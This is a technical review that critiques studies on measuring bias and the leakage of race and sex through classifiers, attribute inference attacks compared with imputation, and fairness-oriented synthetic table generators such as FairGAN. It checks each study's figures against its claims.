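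Tokas and colleagues scored the tree on the same records it had learned from. A decision tree can partly memorise its training data, so the scores may not hold for other people. Even a score of zero would not show that a risk tool was fair. Wang and Russakovsky measured A→Y amplification in the actual COMPAS risk predictions and found it close to zero at nearly every threshold for "high risk", but at all realistic thresholds the races differed widely in the share of people wrongly classed as high risk. Amplification also compares predictions with recorded labels based on arrests, which may reflect biased policing.

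### Rare outcomes and a hiring example

Tokas and colleagues recommend BA→ over DPA when one outcome is normally much rarer than the other. In their example, 100 men and 50 women apply for a job, and the employer hires 25 of each. The hiring rate is 25% for men and 50% for women, a difference that BA→ counts as bias. They argue that DPA would count the data as unbiased because equal numbers of men and women were hired.

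DPA does not treat it that way either when accuracy is the quality function. The employer rejected 100 of the 150 applicants, so an attacker who guesses "rejected" for everyone is right 67% of the time. If the employer had instead hired 30% of the men and 30% of the women, the same attacker would be right 70% of the time, for 105 of the 150 applicants. The process with equal hiring rates would appear more biased only because it produced more rejections.

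A simulation in the same paper was unlikely to expose this problem. Tokas and colleagues began with two groups and two outcomes, each combination with a probability of 0.25. They introduced bias by adding an amount α to one combination and subtracting it from the opposite one. They compared 100 such datasets with 100 sets of predictions made in the same way, and found that DPA behaved much like BA→ except when the data was balanced. But this procedure mainly changes group sizes and outcome frequencies. At α = 0.1, the accuracy of guessing the outcome rises from 50% to 60%, even though the first outcome is almost as common in one group (58%) as in the other (63%).

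### Hiding people in COCO, and ranking models on imSitu

The second experiment tests whether DPA rises when a network relies more on objects to predict gender. Tokas and colleagues used two sets of COCO images with 12 kinds of object. The balanced set had 3,078 images of each gender. The unbalanced set had 8,885 images of men and 6,588 of women, and neither gender appeared with any object more than twice as often as the other. They made three altered versions of each set by hiding part of the person, the whole person, or a full rectangle around the person. They trained a separate VGG16, a standard image recognition network, on each version.

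Gradient-SHAP, which estimates how much each part of an image contributes to a prediction, served as a check. The *attribution score* in the table is the share of the gender prediction that comes from parts of the image outside the person. The other rows show scores for Y→A.

| Data and measure | Original | Part of person hidden | Whole person hidden | Rectangle hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced, attribution score | 0.620 | 0.678 | 0.732 | 0.797 |
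| Unbalanced, DPA | 0.0006 | 0.0013 | 0.0041 | 0.0048 |
| Unbalanced, BA→ | 0.0029 | 0.0072 | 0.0108 | 0.0140 |
| Balanced, attribution score | 0.629 | 0.699 | 0.737 | 0.807 |
| Balanced, DPA | 0.0002 | 0.0007 | 0.0011 | 0.0015 |
| Balanced, BA→ | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |

DPA rises with the attribution score in both datasets, while BA→ stays at zero in the balanced one. Multi→ also rises in both, from 0.0035 to 0.0099 in the balanced dataset, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer DPA to it. DPA's advantage over Multi→ is that it can be negative, but none of these cases required a negative score.

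The increases are also very small. If the quality function is accuracy and the baseline is 50%, a DPA of 0.0015 means the attacker's accuracy rose to 50.15%. The 2025 revision gives identical attribution scores and BA→ results for the same experiment, but its DPA scores are several times larger, so the order of the DPA scores is better evidence than their size.

The revision also adds a test on imSitu that ranks nine models by DPA and by a separate sensitivity measure, then compares the rankings. Tokas and colleagues conclude from the three datasets that DPA is the most reliable metric for classifiers. Nine models are few for comparing rankings, since the correlation must reach about 0.7 before it is unlikely to be due to chance.

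### Sensitivity to the attacker

The last advantage Tokas and colleagues describe is that DPA depends less on the choice of attacker than a plain difference does. They tested this on artificial numbers. The attribute was a random number, and the task was a polynomial of that number plus noise. The simulated model's predictions used the same polynomial with less noise, so they were more closely related to the attribute than the true values were. When Tokas and colleagues varied the depth and width of the attacker networks, the plain difference in quality varied widely, while the difference divided by the sum was fairly stable.

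As with DBAC, division cancels the effect of a weaker attacker only if both scores fall by the same proportion. The inverse of the error, the quality function used here, can roughly meet this condition.

Dividing the difference by the sum, as DPA does, gives little protection against weak attackers when the quality function is accuracy, because a weak attacker's accuracy falls towards chance instead of zero. Suppose the best attackers reach 60% on the true labels and 80% on the model's predictions, where chance is 50%. The plain difference is 0.20 and DPA is 0.143. Attackers that gain only half as much over chance would reach 55% and 65%, which lowers the difference to 0.10 (a 50% drop) and DPA to 0.083 (a 42% drop).

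## What a classifier's output adds to guesses about race and sex

If an attacker sees only a classifier's output, for example because an office publishes its decisions, blind guessing is a fair baseline. An attacker who also has most of a person's file could already guess the person's race or sex from it, so the output matters only if it improves that guess. Researchers have studied both attackers, and much of their disagreement about how much models leak comes from using one attacker's baseline for the other.

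### Guessing from a yes-or-no output

A classifier satisfies *demographic parity* if it gives a positive output equally often in each group. The *demographic parity gap* is the difference between the two groups' rates, p₁ and p₀:

Δ = |p₁ − p₀|

Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, proved that this gap determines how well anyone can guess the group from a yes-or-no output. An attacker has only four possible rules. Two of them ignore the output and always name the same group, which gives a balanced accuracy of one half. Another rule guesses group 1 after a positive output and group 0 after a negative one. It is right for a share p₁ of group 1 and a share 1 − p₀ of group 0, so its balanced accuracy is

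(p₁ + 1 − p₀)/2 = 1/2 + (p₁ − p₀)/2

Reversing all of its guesses gives 1/2 − (p₁ − p₀)/2. The best attacker uses whichever version is above one half and reaches

1/2 + Δ/2

A model that reproduced the flags in the 1,000-person benefits example would flag 60% of the minority and 20% of the majority. The gap is 40 points, so the best balanced accuracy is 50% plus half the gap, or 70%, which matches the figure found earlier by counting. This formula holds for any model and any group sizes, so an auditor who knows the two rates doesn't need to train an attacker.

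### Why scores can reveal more

Many classifiers produce a probability, or score, and then compare it with a threshold. An attacker who sees the score can guess the group in which that score is more common. This gives the best possible balanced accuracy, 1/2 + TV/2, where TV is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the groups' chances of having a score in any given set. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018) gives the corresponding result for predicting a protected attribute from all the columns of a table. The demographic parity gap is the difference for one set, the scores above the threshold, so it can't be larger than TV.

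Suppose the benefits model gives each unflagged file a score of 0.1 or 0.4. Among minority members, 60% are flagged, 30% score 0.4 and 10% score 0.1. Among majority members, the shares are 20%, 20% and 60%. An attacker who guesses "minority" for flagged files and for scores of 0.4 is right for 90% of the minority and 60% of the majority. This is a balanced accuracy of 75%, compared with 70% when the attacker uses only the flags.

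A classifier's scores can reveal a person's group even when its decisions reveal nothing, as in the earlier handbag example. Aalmoes and colleagues proved that scores leak nothing about the group only when their whole distribution is the same in both groups.

They also measured the difference on four datasets. The networks under attack predicted high income (from 1994 census records), re-arrest (COMPAS), heavy use of medical care (MEPS) and whether a photograph showed someone over 35 (LFW). Race and sex were not among the inputs. The table gives the attackers' balanced accuracy in percent.

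| Dataset | Race, from decisions | Race, from scores (fixed threshold) | Race, from scores (adjusted threshold) | Sex, from decisions | Sex, from scores (fixed threshold) | Sex, from scores (adjusted threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 56 | 50 | 61 | 58 | 56 | 68 |
| COMPAS | 62 | 62 | 62 | 57 | 50 | 57 |
| MEPS | 53 | 52 | 60 | 55 | 55 | 62 |
| LFW | 61 | 50 | 61 | 78 | 77 | 79 |

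Scores revealed 5 to 10 points more than decisions on the census and medical data, but almost nothing extra on the other two datasets.

The fixed-threshold attackers named a group only when their own estimate for it passed 50%. In the census data 90% of people are white, so such an attacker almost never guesses "non-white", and its balanced accuracy stays at 50%. Aalmoes and colleagues instead chose the threshold that came closest to a perfect attack, by minimising

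(1 − true positive rate)² + (false positive rate)²

This is an improvement, but it does not maximise balanced accuracy. It would choose a threshold that identifies 75% of one group with a 25% false alarm rate over one that identifies 60% with a 5% rate, although the second has the higher balanced accuracy (77.5% against 75%). The figures for scores may therefore be slightly low. Some are also imprecise. The COMPAS attackers had only 247 test cases in each split, and the LFW results for race varied by about ten points between runs.

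Removing the protected attribute from the training data reduced leakage by different amounts across datasets. In *DIKAIOS*, Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022) tried to infer the attribute from the scores of networks trained with and without it. Leaving out race lowered the attack's balanced accuracy from 73% to 62% on COMPAS and from 68% to 60% on the census data, but only from 83% to 80% on law student records.

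### What fairness training removes

If leakage from a decision depends only on the demographic parity gap, closing the gap should also stop the attack. Aalmoes and colleagues tested two methods for closing it. *Exponentiated gradient descent* trains several classifiers and picks among them at random, with probabilities set to satisfy a fairness constraint, here demographic parity. *Adversarial debiasing* trains a network against a second network, which is trained to predict race or sex from the first network's output, much like the critic in the image experiments.

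Both methods brought the attackers' balanced accuracy close to 50% on all four datasets. For exponentiated gradient descent, this largely follows mathematically, because a gap of zero means a balanced accuracy of 50%. The experiment shows only that the gap stayed small for people outside the training data. The result for adversarial debiasing is more informative, because the attackers received scores and were trained separately from the network's own adversary. An attacker is also less likely to miss a pattern in a single score than in a network's internal representation, because a score is a simpler input.

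The protection cost accuracy. Exponentiated gradient descent reduced it by 15% on the census data and 5% on the medical data. Some loss is unavoidable when the groups' true rates differ. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves that under demographic parity

error in group 0 + error in group 1 ≥ difference in base rates

The *base rate* is the share of a group whose true label is positive. In the benefits office, the base rates are 60% and 20%, so the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 40 points. In the census data, Aalmoes and colleagues found a 20-point difference by race, so the average error across the two groups must be at least 10%. But their census network in the *DIKAIOS* experiments was wrong about 17% of the time without any fairness constraint. The theorem therefore doesn't explain a loss as large as 15%, and a better method might achieve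 parity with a smaller loss.

*DIKAIOS* had also reached a less favourable conclusion about the same two methods. In its experiments, leakage from the "fair" models rose and fell with no consistent pattern as the minority's share of the data changed. All of those models had passed the four-fifths test, which may partly explain this. A model that gives positive outputs to 80% of one group and 65% of the other passes, with a ratio of 0.81, but the 15-point gap still allows guesses about group membership with a balanced accuracy of 57.5%. For an auditor concerned with leakage, the gap is therefore more useful than the ratio.

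### Equalized odds and the make-up of a training set

*Equalized odds* is a different fairness requirement. It asks for the same true positive rate (TPR) in both groups and the same false positive rate (FPR), but lets the groups' overall rates of positive outputs differ. If the base rates are π₁ and π₀, the demographic parity gap of a model that satisfies equalized odds is

Δ = |π₁ − π₀| × |TPR − FPR|

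A model that reproduced the caseworkers' flags perfectly would satisfy equalized odds, with a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, but an attacker could still use its output to guess ethnicity with 70% balanced accuracy. With a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1, the attacker's balanced accuracy would be 64%. Aalmoes and colleagues proved that, under equalized odds, leakage disappears only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are unrelated to the true labels.

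Equalized odds may offer more protection against *distribution inference*, in which the attacker wants to know the make-up of the training data rather than one person's group. Naidu (2026), in *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks*, considers a developer who trains a model on one of two known populations. The attacker can query the model and tries to guess which population the developer used. Naidu's bound is

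attacker's advantage ≤ Δ_EO × W

Δ_EO is the difference between the groups' true positive rates or the difference between their false positive rates, whichever is larger. W measures how much the two populations differ in their mix of groups among people with the same label. It is 1 if one population is all male and the other all female, and 0 if they have the same mix.

The proof starts with the people who have one particular label. If a share q of them belong to group 1, and the model gives positive outputs at rates r₁ and r₀ in groups 1 and 0, then their overall rate is r₀ + q(r₁ − r₀). Moving to the other population changes q, which changes the overall rate by (r₁ − r₀) times the change in q. Since the gap between r₁ and r₀ is at most Δ_EO, averaging over the labels gives the bound. The averaging assumes that each label is equally common in both populations.

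The proof limits how differently one model behaves on two populations, but the attacker has to tell apart two models, one trained on each population. Suppose training on the first population produced a model that approves everyone, and training on the second produced one that rejects everyone. Both models satisfy equalized odds perfectly, so the bound is zero, but a single query would reveal which population the developer had used. The theorem therefore doesn't support Naidu's statement that a perfectly fair model leaks nothing.

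Naidu's experiments measure a narrower quantity, the difference in a model's accuracy between the two groups. He trained each model on one group, then fine-tuned it mostly on the other with a penalty for violating equalized odds. On recent census data from California, the accuracy gap between men and women fell from 14.3% to 2.5%. The gap fell in five of the six main comparisons, but on the sixth, COMPAS, it rose from 2.0% to 3.4%. Most of the improvement seems to come from training the model on both groups. The same fine-tuning without a fairness penalty reduced the gap between men and women to 4.2%. When a tenth of the original training set came from the other sex, the gap was at most 1.6% before any fine-tuning. With a very strong penalty, the gap widened to 10.8%, and in eight of ten runs it exceeded the supposed limit.

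### Attackers who know the rest of the file

To query a model about someone, an attacker usually has to supply that person's details, which may themselves reveal race or sex. The attribute inference attacks of Fredrikson, Yeom and Mehnaz assume an attacker who has every column of a person's record except the sensitive one, and who also knows the true label. The model must take the sensitive attribute as an input. The attacker fills in each possible value in turn, submits the completed records and compares the outputs. The attacks differ in how they choose among the values:

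- Fredrikson and colleagues (2014) preferred values whose predicted label fitted the true one, given the model's usual pattern of mistakes, and weighted them by how common they were. In their warfarin study, as *Robust Privacy* (2026) recounts, the model predicted a dose and the attacker inferred genetic markers.
- Yeom and colleagues (2018) tested whether each completed record looked like part of the training data, judging by the model's confidence in the true label. Among the values that passed, they chose the most common.
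- Mehnaz and colleagues (2022) chose the value that led to the correct label. If every value did, they took the one with the most confident prediction, and if none did, the one with the least confident.

Mehnaz and colleagues also designed a version of the attack that needs only the predicted label, so hiding a model's confidence is not enough to prevent it. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025) credits them with the first evidence that such attacks succeed more often against some groups than others.

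### The comparison with imputation

Since the 1970s, statisticians have filled gaps in survey data by predicting a missing value from the person's other answers, which is called *imputation*. Someone with similar records to learn from can guess race or sex this way without access to the classifier. Jayaraman and Evans argued in 2022 that earlier studies had not checked whether their attacks did better than imputation.

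The comparison used two large, purpose-built datasets. Census19 has 1.7 million US census records from 2019, and the model predicted whether a person earned more than $90,000. Texas-100X has 925,000 hospital records, and the model predicted which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. For each dataset, the model was a small neural network trained on 50,000 records. The imputer was also a neural network, but it was trained on other records and never used the model.

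They tested the attacks of Yeom and Mehnaz and two of their own. A *confidence attack* picks the value that makes the model most confident in the true label. A *weighted* version multiplies that confidence by the probability from the imputer. They left out Fredrikson's attack because Mehnaz and colleagues had already outperformed it. The table gives plain accuracy in percent.

| Method | Census19, sex | Census19, race | Texas-100X, sex | Texas-100X, ethnicity |
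|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the most common value | 52 | 78 | 62 | 72 |
| Imputation, no model | 59 | 82 | 66 | 72 |
| Yeom | 57 | 65 | 57 | 58 |
| Mehnaz | 63 | 6 | 59 | 60 |
| Confidence attack | 63 | 6 | 62 | 64 |
| Weighted confidence attack | 64 | 83 | 68 | 74 |

For race and ethnicity, the attacks of Yeom and Mehnaz did worse than always guessing the largest group. Two attacks scored 6% for race, below the 14% expected from picking one of the seven categories at random. Both ignore how common each category is, so they can assign a rare category to thousands of people because it makes the model slightly more confident.

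Bayes' theorem shows why the model's output usually adds little. Write v for a person's other attributes, t for a possible value of the sensitive one and y for the true label. Then

P(t | v, y) ∝ P(t | v) × P(y | v, t)

Imputation estimates P(t | v), and the model estimates P(y | v, t). Suppose a person's file suggests a 30% chance that they belong to a minority. The model gives their true label a probability of 0.5 if the form says "minority" and 0.4 if it says "majority". The updated chance is

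0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 35%

The best guess is still "majority", but a confidence attack would produce "minority" because it compares only 0.5 with 0.4. The model's output can change the best guess only if changing the sensitive attribute alone has a large effect on that output, which is uncommon when the other columns already contain most of the relevant information.

Jayaraman and Evans concluded that earlier attacks revealed nothing beyond imputation, although in their table three of the attacks beat the imputer by 4 or 5 points for sex in Census19, and the weighted attack was ahead in all four columns. The attackers also knew the true label, which the imputer, as Jayaraman and Evans define it, did not use. Income is related to sex, so knowing whether someone earned more than $90,000 would have helped the imputer too. Some or all of the attacks' advantage may therefore come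 from the label rather than the model.

### Reading the model's internal workings

Average accuracy can also hide the most serious cases, in which an attacker picks out members of a minority. The earlier test measured this risk by having attackers list the 100 Texas patients most likely to be Hispanic. Jayaraman and Evans gave each attacker 10,000 candidates from the training data, and ran a matching test for Asian people in Census19. Random lists would be right 28% of the time for Hispanic patients and 6% of the time for Asian people.

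The study compared *black-box* attackers, who see only the model's outputs, with *white-box* attackers, who can read the activity of individual neurons. The white-box attacker starts with some records whose ethnicity it knows and changes every entry to "Hispanic". It then looks for neurons that are more active for the people who really are Hispanic. Because all the records now list the same ethnicity, these neurons must be responding to the other columns. The attacker uses the ten most informative neurons to score new people.

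The table shows the percentage of correct names in the top 100 for each number of records from the same population that the attacker could learn from. In the combined attacks, a decision tree merges the model's signal with the imputer's probability.

| Attacker | Texas, 5,000 records | Texas, 500 | Texas, 50 | Census, 5,000 | Census, 500 | Census, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation | 62 | 39 | 24 | 91 | 25 | 55 |
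| Black-box | 28 | 28 | 28 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Black-box and imputation | 60 | 42 | 33 | 89 | 27 | 60 |
| White-box | 49 | 52 | 47 | 85 | 82 | 67 |
| White-box and imputation | 64 | 51 | 50 | 87 | 85 | 73 |

The black-box attack alone was no better than a random list. When Jayaraman and Evans combined it with imputation in the Texas data, the decision tree made almost no use of the model's confidence. The white-box attack was much better than imputation when the attacker had few records, because the network had already been trained on 50,000 of them.

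The gap between 82% and 25% for the census attacker with 500 records overstates the benefit of seeing the classifier's output. The 25% comes from an imputer that reached 55% with only 50 records, so an attacker could have improved on it by discarding most of the data. A stronger imputer would narrow the gap. *SoK* (2026), a study of attacks on released tables, says that "every better imputer is a better attack", and its tests include a transformer pre-trained for tabular prediction.

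Even with 5,000 records, the white-box attack found some people whom the imputer had missed. In the Texas data, about 76 of the 10,000 candidates had a strong white-box signal, but the imputer gave them less than a 30% chance of being Hispanic. About 39 of them were Hispanic, so guessing that all 76 were would be wrong about half the time. This is still the study's best evidence that access to a model can expose particular people.

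### Harm from correlations

The white-box attack worked equally well on people who were not in the training data. When Jayaraman and Evans removed the 39 exposed patients and retrained the model, about 23 of them were still exposed, and another 11 people became exposed. Training with differential privacy did not help either. On Texas-100X it cut the model's test accuracy from 46% to 30%, while the combined attacker with 50 records was right 52% of the time, up from 50%. Differential privacy limits the influence of any one record, but the attacker was using patterns that thousands of records share.

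Jayaraman and Evans reject the objection that such inferences violate nobody's privacy, arguing that a person harmed by one has no reason to care whether it came from their own record or from other people's. The source does affect the remedy. People can withhold their own records, but this doesn't prevent inferences from population patterns, so the developer would have to restrict access to the model or limit what it reveals.

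An audit can miss this harm if its baseline uses records that a realistic attacker would lack. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026), an audit of synthetic data, compares its attack with a baseline learned from records that the attacker does not have. This comparison isolates what the release reveals beyond population statistics, but it leaves out any harm the release does by revealing those statistics to an attacker who lacked them. An auditor who wants to measure harm should give the imputer only the records that a realistic attacker would have.

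### A COVID-19 test and a ceiling for leakage

An attack on a model has to do better than imputation. In *Privacy-Aware Early Detection of COVID-19 Through Adversarial Training*, Rohanian, Kouchaki and colleagues (2022) also looked for an upper limit on how well an attack could do. They trained networks to predict the result of a COVID-19 test from blood tests and vital signs taken when patients arrived at hospitals in Oxford. Age, gender and ethnicity were not inputs, but blood tests carry information about all three. Healthy men and women, for example, have different reference ranges.

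Rohanian and colleagues first trained attacker models directly on patients' measurements and called the models' scores the upper bound on leakage. They then attacked the *encoder*, the part of a network that turns those measurements into an internal representation, in one ordinary network and two protected ones. They had trained one protected network to defeat three adversary models that predicted age, gender and ethnicity, and the other on representations with small, deliberately harmful disturbances added. The table gives the attackers' AUC, where chance is 0.5.

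| Attribute | Measurements | Ordinary network | Trained against adversaries | Trained with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (two groups) | 0.888 | 0.813 | 0.574 | 0.472 |
| Gender | 0.910 | 0.693 | 0.457 | 0.519 |
| Ethnicity (white or non-white) | 0.674 | 0.627 | 0.511 | 0.487 |

The protection seemed to reduce predictive performance only slightly. The AUC for predicting the COVID-19 result was 0.862 for the ordinary network and about 0.856 for the protected ones.

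However, Rohanian and colleagues tested the protected networks with attackers trained on the ordinary network and did not train new ones. Two networks can store the same information in different neurons, so an attacker trained on one may fail on the other even if no information has been removed. A simple control would have been to train a second ordinary network from a different random start and try the same attackers on it. Elazar and Goldberg had already shown, with tweets, that a newly trained attacker can recover information that an earlier adversary could not. The last two columns therefore show only that the old attackers fail on the protected networks, which may still contain the information.

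The ceiling may be too low, because the data-processing inequality applies only to the *best possible* attackers. If the attacker trained on the measurements is poor, a good attacker on the representation could exceed the ceiling.

The limit also applies only to the best achievable value of a score, so the figures from two particular attackers can exceed it. Recall, here the share of a group that an attacker finds, depends heavily on the attacker's threshold. For age, gender and ethnicity, recall was higher on the ordinary network's representation than on the measurements, which were supposed to give an "upper bound". For ethnicity, it was 78% on the representation and 67% on the measurements.

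Plain accuracy can understate leakage when one group is in the majority. Rohanian and colleagues counted a network as private if an attacker's accuracy did not exceed the largest group's share. White patients made up 67% of the test set, and an attacker using the raw measurements guessed ethnicity correctly only 62% of the time. By that definition, the unprotected blood tests would count as private, despite an AUC of 0.674. The ethnicity labels were also unreliable, because Rohanian and colleagues counted patients who had not stated their ethnicity as non-white.

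A trained ceiling is valid if the reference attacker is at least as good as any attacker on the representation, and if the representation depends on the protected attribute only through the blood test measurements. Both attackers must also be evaluated on the same population with the same score. An analyst can partly meet the first condition by having the reference attacker run the encoder on the measurements and then apply the strongest attack found on the representation. The ceiling then holds, apart from sampling error, against every attack the analyst has tried. To cover untried attacks, the analyst would need an upper limit on how well any rule could predict the attribute from the measurements.

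## Synthetic tables that hide or strengthen group differences

A table generator is a model that learns from real records and produces artificial ones with the same columns. It may preserve, weaken or strengthen the link between a protected attribute and the other columns, and common quality checks can miss such changes.

Suppose the benefits office replaces its 1,000 files with synthetic ones. Every synthetic version has 200 minority members and 280 flagged files, like the real data.

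| Table | Majority flagged | Minority flagged | Balanced accuracy of guessing ethnicity from the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, or copied faithfully | 160 of 800 (20%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 70% |
| Weakened | 224 of 800 (28%) | 56 of 200 (28%) | 50% |
| Strengthened | 100 of 800 (12.5%) | 180 of 200 (90%) | 89% |

Checking one column at a time would give all three tables a perfect score. Checking pairs of columns reveals the difference, but analysts often average the pairwise scores over the whole table. In a table with sex and 80 diagnoses, only 80 of the 3,240 pairs include sex, so the average can be excellent even if the generator got all 80 wrong.

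### FairGAN's two discriminators

A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into records, and the discriminator classifies records as real or generated. An ordinary GAN reproduces discriminatory patterns in the real data along with everything else. *FairGAN* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2018) adds a second discriminator to remove these patterns.

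Their generator takes a person's sex, drawn in the real proportions, and produces the other columns, X, and a decision, Y. The first discriminator receives all of these and guesses whether the record is real. The second receives only X and Y from synthetic records and guesses the sex, so it is an attacker that trains alongside the generator. When both discriminators are as good as possible, the generator minimises, apart from a constant,

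2 × D(real records, synthetic records) + 2λ × D(synthetic women, synthetic men)

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. The weight λ sets how much realism the generator gives up for fairness. If real women and men differ, the two terms can't both be zero. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (2026) points out that fair synthesis therefore deliberately aims for a distribution that differs from the real one.

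Xu, Yuan and colleagues used the Adult data, which record whether someone earns more than $50,000, to compare FairGAN with an ordinary GAN and with a simpler generator that copies the other columns and then assigns sex at random. They also trained classifiers to predict income without using sex. The table gives the gap between men and women in percentage points, first in recorded income and then in the predictions of a linear classifier.

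| Training data | Gap in the table | Gap when tested on synthetic people | Gap when tested on real people | Accuracy on real people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 19.9 | – | 17.8 | 84.7 |
| Ordinary GAN | 18.0 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 83.6 |
| Sex assigned at random | 0.3 | 0.2 | 15.8 | 83.4 |
| FairGAN | 4.1 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 82.2 |

When Xu, Yuan and colleagues assigned sex at random in a synthetic table, the table looked almost perfectly fair, but a classifier trained on it treated real men and women nearly as differently as before. The other columns had kept their real distribution, so the classifier learned much the same rule for predicting income. Measuring each table's distance from the real data while ignoring sex did not reveal the problem, because all three generators scored between 0.0226 and 0.0233, and the one that assigned sex at random came closest to the real data.

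### How much FairGAN removed, and at what cost

Xu, Yuan and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine to predict sex from X. Its balanced error rate was 0.154 on the real data and 0.386 on FairGAN's data. Balanced accuracy therefore fell from 84.6% to 61.4%, but remained 11 points above chance. A non-linear classifier might have predicted sex more accurately.

They did not report the balanced error for the ordinary GAN, so some of the increase may come from imperfections that any synthetic table would have. Their claim that FairGAN's data is free from disparate impact is too strong, because under the disparate impact theorem and its later refinement, a balanced error below 0.40 means that some rule based on X would breach the four-fifths rule.

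Training on FairGAN's synthetic data instead of real data lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points for an ordinary GAN. About three quarters of the people in the Adult data earn $50,000 or less, so always guessing "low income" is right about 75% of the time. FairGAN lost roughly a quarter of the accuracy that real data adds over that baseline.

The fairness gain also varied between tables. Across five FairGAN tables, the gap on real people averaged 4.6 points, with a standard deviation of 4.2. With a decision tree instead of the linear classifier, the gap averaged 7.5 points, with a standard deviation of 6.4. Someone who receives a single FairGAN table can't assume it matches the average.

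### Judging a table by outcome gaps

Later fair generators use other techniques. According to *FairDiffuseVQVAE* (2026), DECAF (2021) makes fairness edits based on causal relationships, and FairTabDDPM (2025) adds a fairness penalty to a diffusion model, which turns noise into records step by step.

*FairFinGAN* (Le Quy, Nguyen Tuan and colleagues, 2026) first trains a generator for realism, then penalises it whenever a classifier trained on real data gives positive outputs to one synthetic group more often than to another. A second version penalises gaps between groups in the true and false positive rates. The evaluation measures the gap in recorded outcomes, then trains four ordinary classifiers and compares how they treat each group. It does not include an attacker that tries to guess the protected attribute.

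The penalty sometimes overshot. In the Adult data, the share of people with high incomes differed by 10.4 points between racial groups. The first version of FairFinGAN produced a gap of 65.3 points in the opposite direction, while the second reduced the gap to 0.4. Someone who saw only the income label could therefore guess race with a balanced accuracy of 55% in the real data and 83% in the first synthetic table. A small outcome gap, like the second version's, does not rule out leakage through the other columns.

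The classifier results are harder to use because Le Quy and colleagues appear to have tested the classifiers on synthetic records. On the German credit data, a classifier trained on records from CTGAN, a standard generator, had an accuracy of 81% but a balanced accuracy of 50%. When balanced accuracy is 50%, accuracy can't exceed the share of the larger class, which is only 70% in the real data, so the test records must have had a different mix of classes. FairGAN's comparison with randomly assigned sex showed how misleading a test on synthetic records can be. The German classifier also gave positive outputs to men and women at equal rates, although it had learned nothing useful about credit.

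### Three ways to test for the attribute

An auditor can train an attacker on real or synthetic records and test it on either. *Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs* (Hyland, Esteban and Rätsch, 2017) proposed training on synthetic data and testing on real data, and the reverse, to judge how useful generated records were. The same tests work when the target is a protected attribute.

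Suppose 80% of real women and 20% of real men have a certain diagnosis. An attacker trained and tested on real records to predict sex from the diagnosis then has an AUC of 0.80. The table shows what happens when a generator changes the link between sex and diagnosis, assuming plenty of records.

| What the generator did | Women with diagnosis | Men with diagnosis | Synthetic to synthetic | Synthetic to real | Real to synthetic |
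|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied the link | 80% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Strengthened it | 90% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Weakened it | 60% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Reversed it | 20% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Training and testing an attacker on synthetic records measures how strongly sex is linked to the other columns in the synthetic table. Comparing its score with that of an attacker trained and tested on real records shows whether the generator strengthened or weakened the link overall. This test can't detect a reversed link, because the attacker learns the reversed rule.

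Training on synthetic records and testing on real ones shows whether patterns in the synthetic table hold for real people. It also measures how well an attacker could use a released table to guess a real person's attribute. In the example, this test detects the reversal but not a change in strength, because the attacker learns the same rule whether the link is strong or weak. With many columns, the score also falls if the generator distorts their relative importance.

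Training on real records and testing on synthetic ones shows whether the synthetic groups differ in the same ways as the real ones. It can miss new clues that the generator has introduced, since an attacker trained on real data has not learned to use them. It can also miss a lack of variety because, as Hyland and colleagues note, the score need not fall when a generator produces only a few kinds of record. *How good is my GAN?* (Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari, 2018) makes a similar distinction for images. It likens the score from training on synthetic images and testing on real ones to recall, because it depends on variety, and the score from the reverse procedure to precision, because it depends on realism.

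### Sex differences in a million-patient diabetes cohort

Ortuño, de la Oliva Roque and colleagues (2026), in *High‐Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million‐Patient Diabetes Cohort*, ran both cross-tests on the diagnosis histories of 908,673 adults with diabetes in Andalusia, Spain. They trained a generator several times, produced 800,000 synthetic patients each time, and discarded about 12% of them as unusable. They then trained logistic regressions to predict a patient's sex.

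Predictors trained on synthetic patients and tested on real ones had an AUC of about 0.65 to 0.80, compared with about 0.60 to 0.72 for predictors trained on real patients and tested on synthetic ones. Ortuño and colleagues suggest that the generator may have strengthened the features that distinguish the sexes.

The scores fit the opposite explanation better. In the invented example, strengthening the link makes the real-to-synthetic score the higher of the two, but here it was the lower. A predictor trained on hundreds of thousands of real patients should do about as well on other real patients as one trained on synthetic records, so the real-to-real AUROC was probably at least about 0.80. Yet predictors trained on real patients reached no more than about 0.72 on synthetic ones. Real sex differences had apparently become weaker or changed form in the synthetic data. The synthetic patients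 could still have contained new sex differences that these predictors did not use. Comparing the real-to-real and synthetic-to-synthetic scores would show whether the overall link became stronger, but the main article gives neither.

The generator also produced too many women. The surplus alone should barely affect the AUROC, which compares randomly chosen women with randomly chosen men, but it could matter if the extra women had medical histories typical of men. Suppose the example above has 100 women and 100 men, and a generator labels 25 men as women without changing their diagnoses. Of the 125 synthetic women, 85 (68%) have the diagnosis. The real-to-synthetic AUROC falls to 0.74, while the synthetic-to-real AUROC stays at 0.80. Such mislabeling would produce both the surplus of women and the asymmetry, although the surplus in the study was smaller and Ortuño and colleagues did not test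 this explanation.

They attribute the errors to how common each disease is. In runs with a larger surplus of women, hypertension shifted towards women (a correlation of 0.64), while autism spectrum disorder shifted towards men (−0.74). These are among the strongest correlations for about 80 diseases over at most ten runs. Chance alone would produce roughly one correlation as strong as the one for autism, so the evidence about particular diseases is weak.

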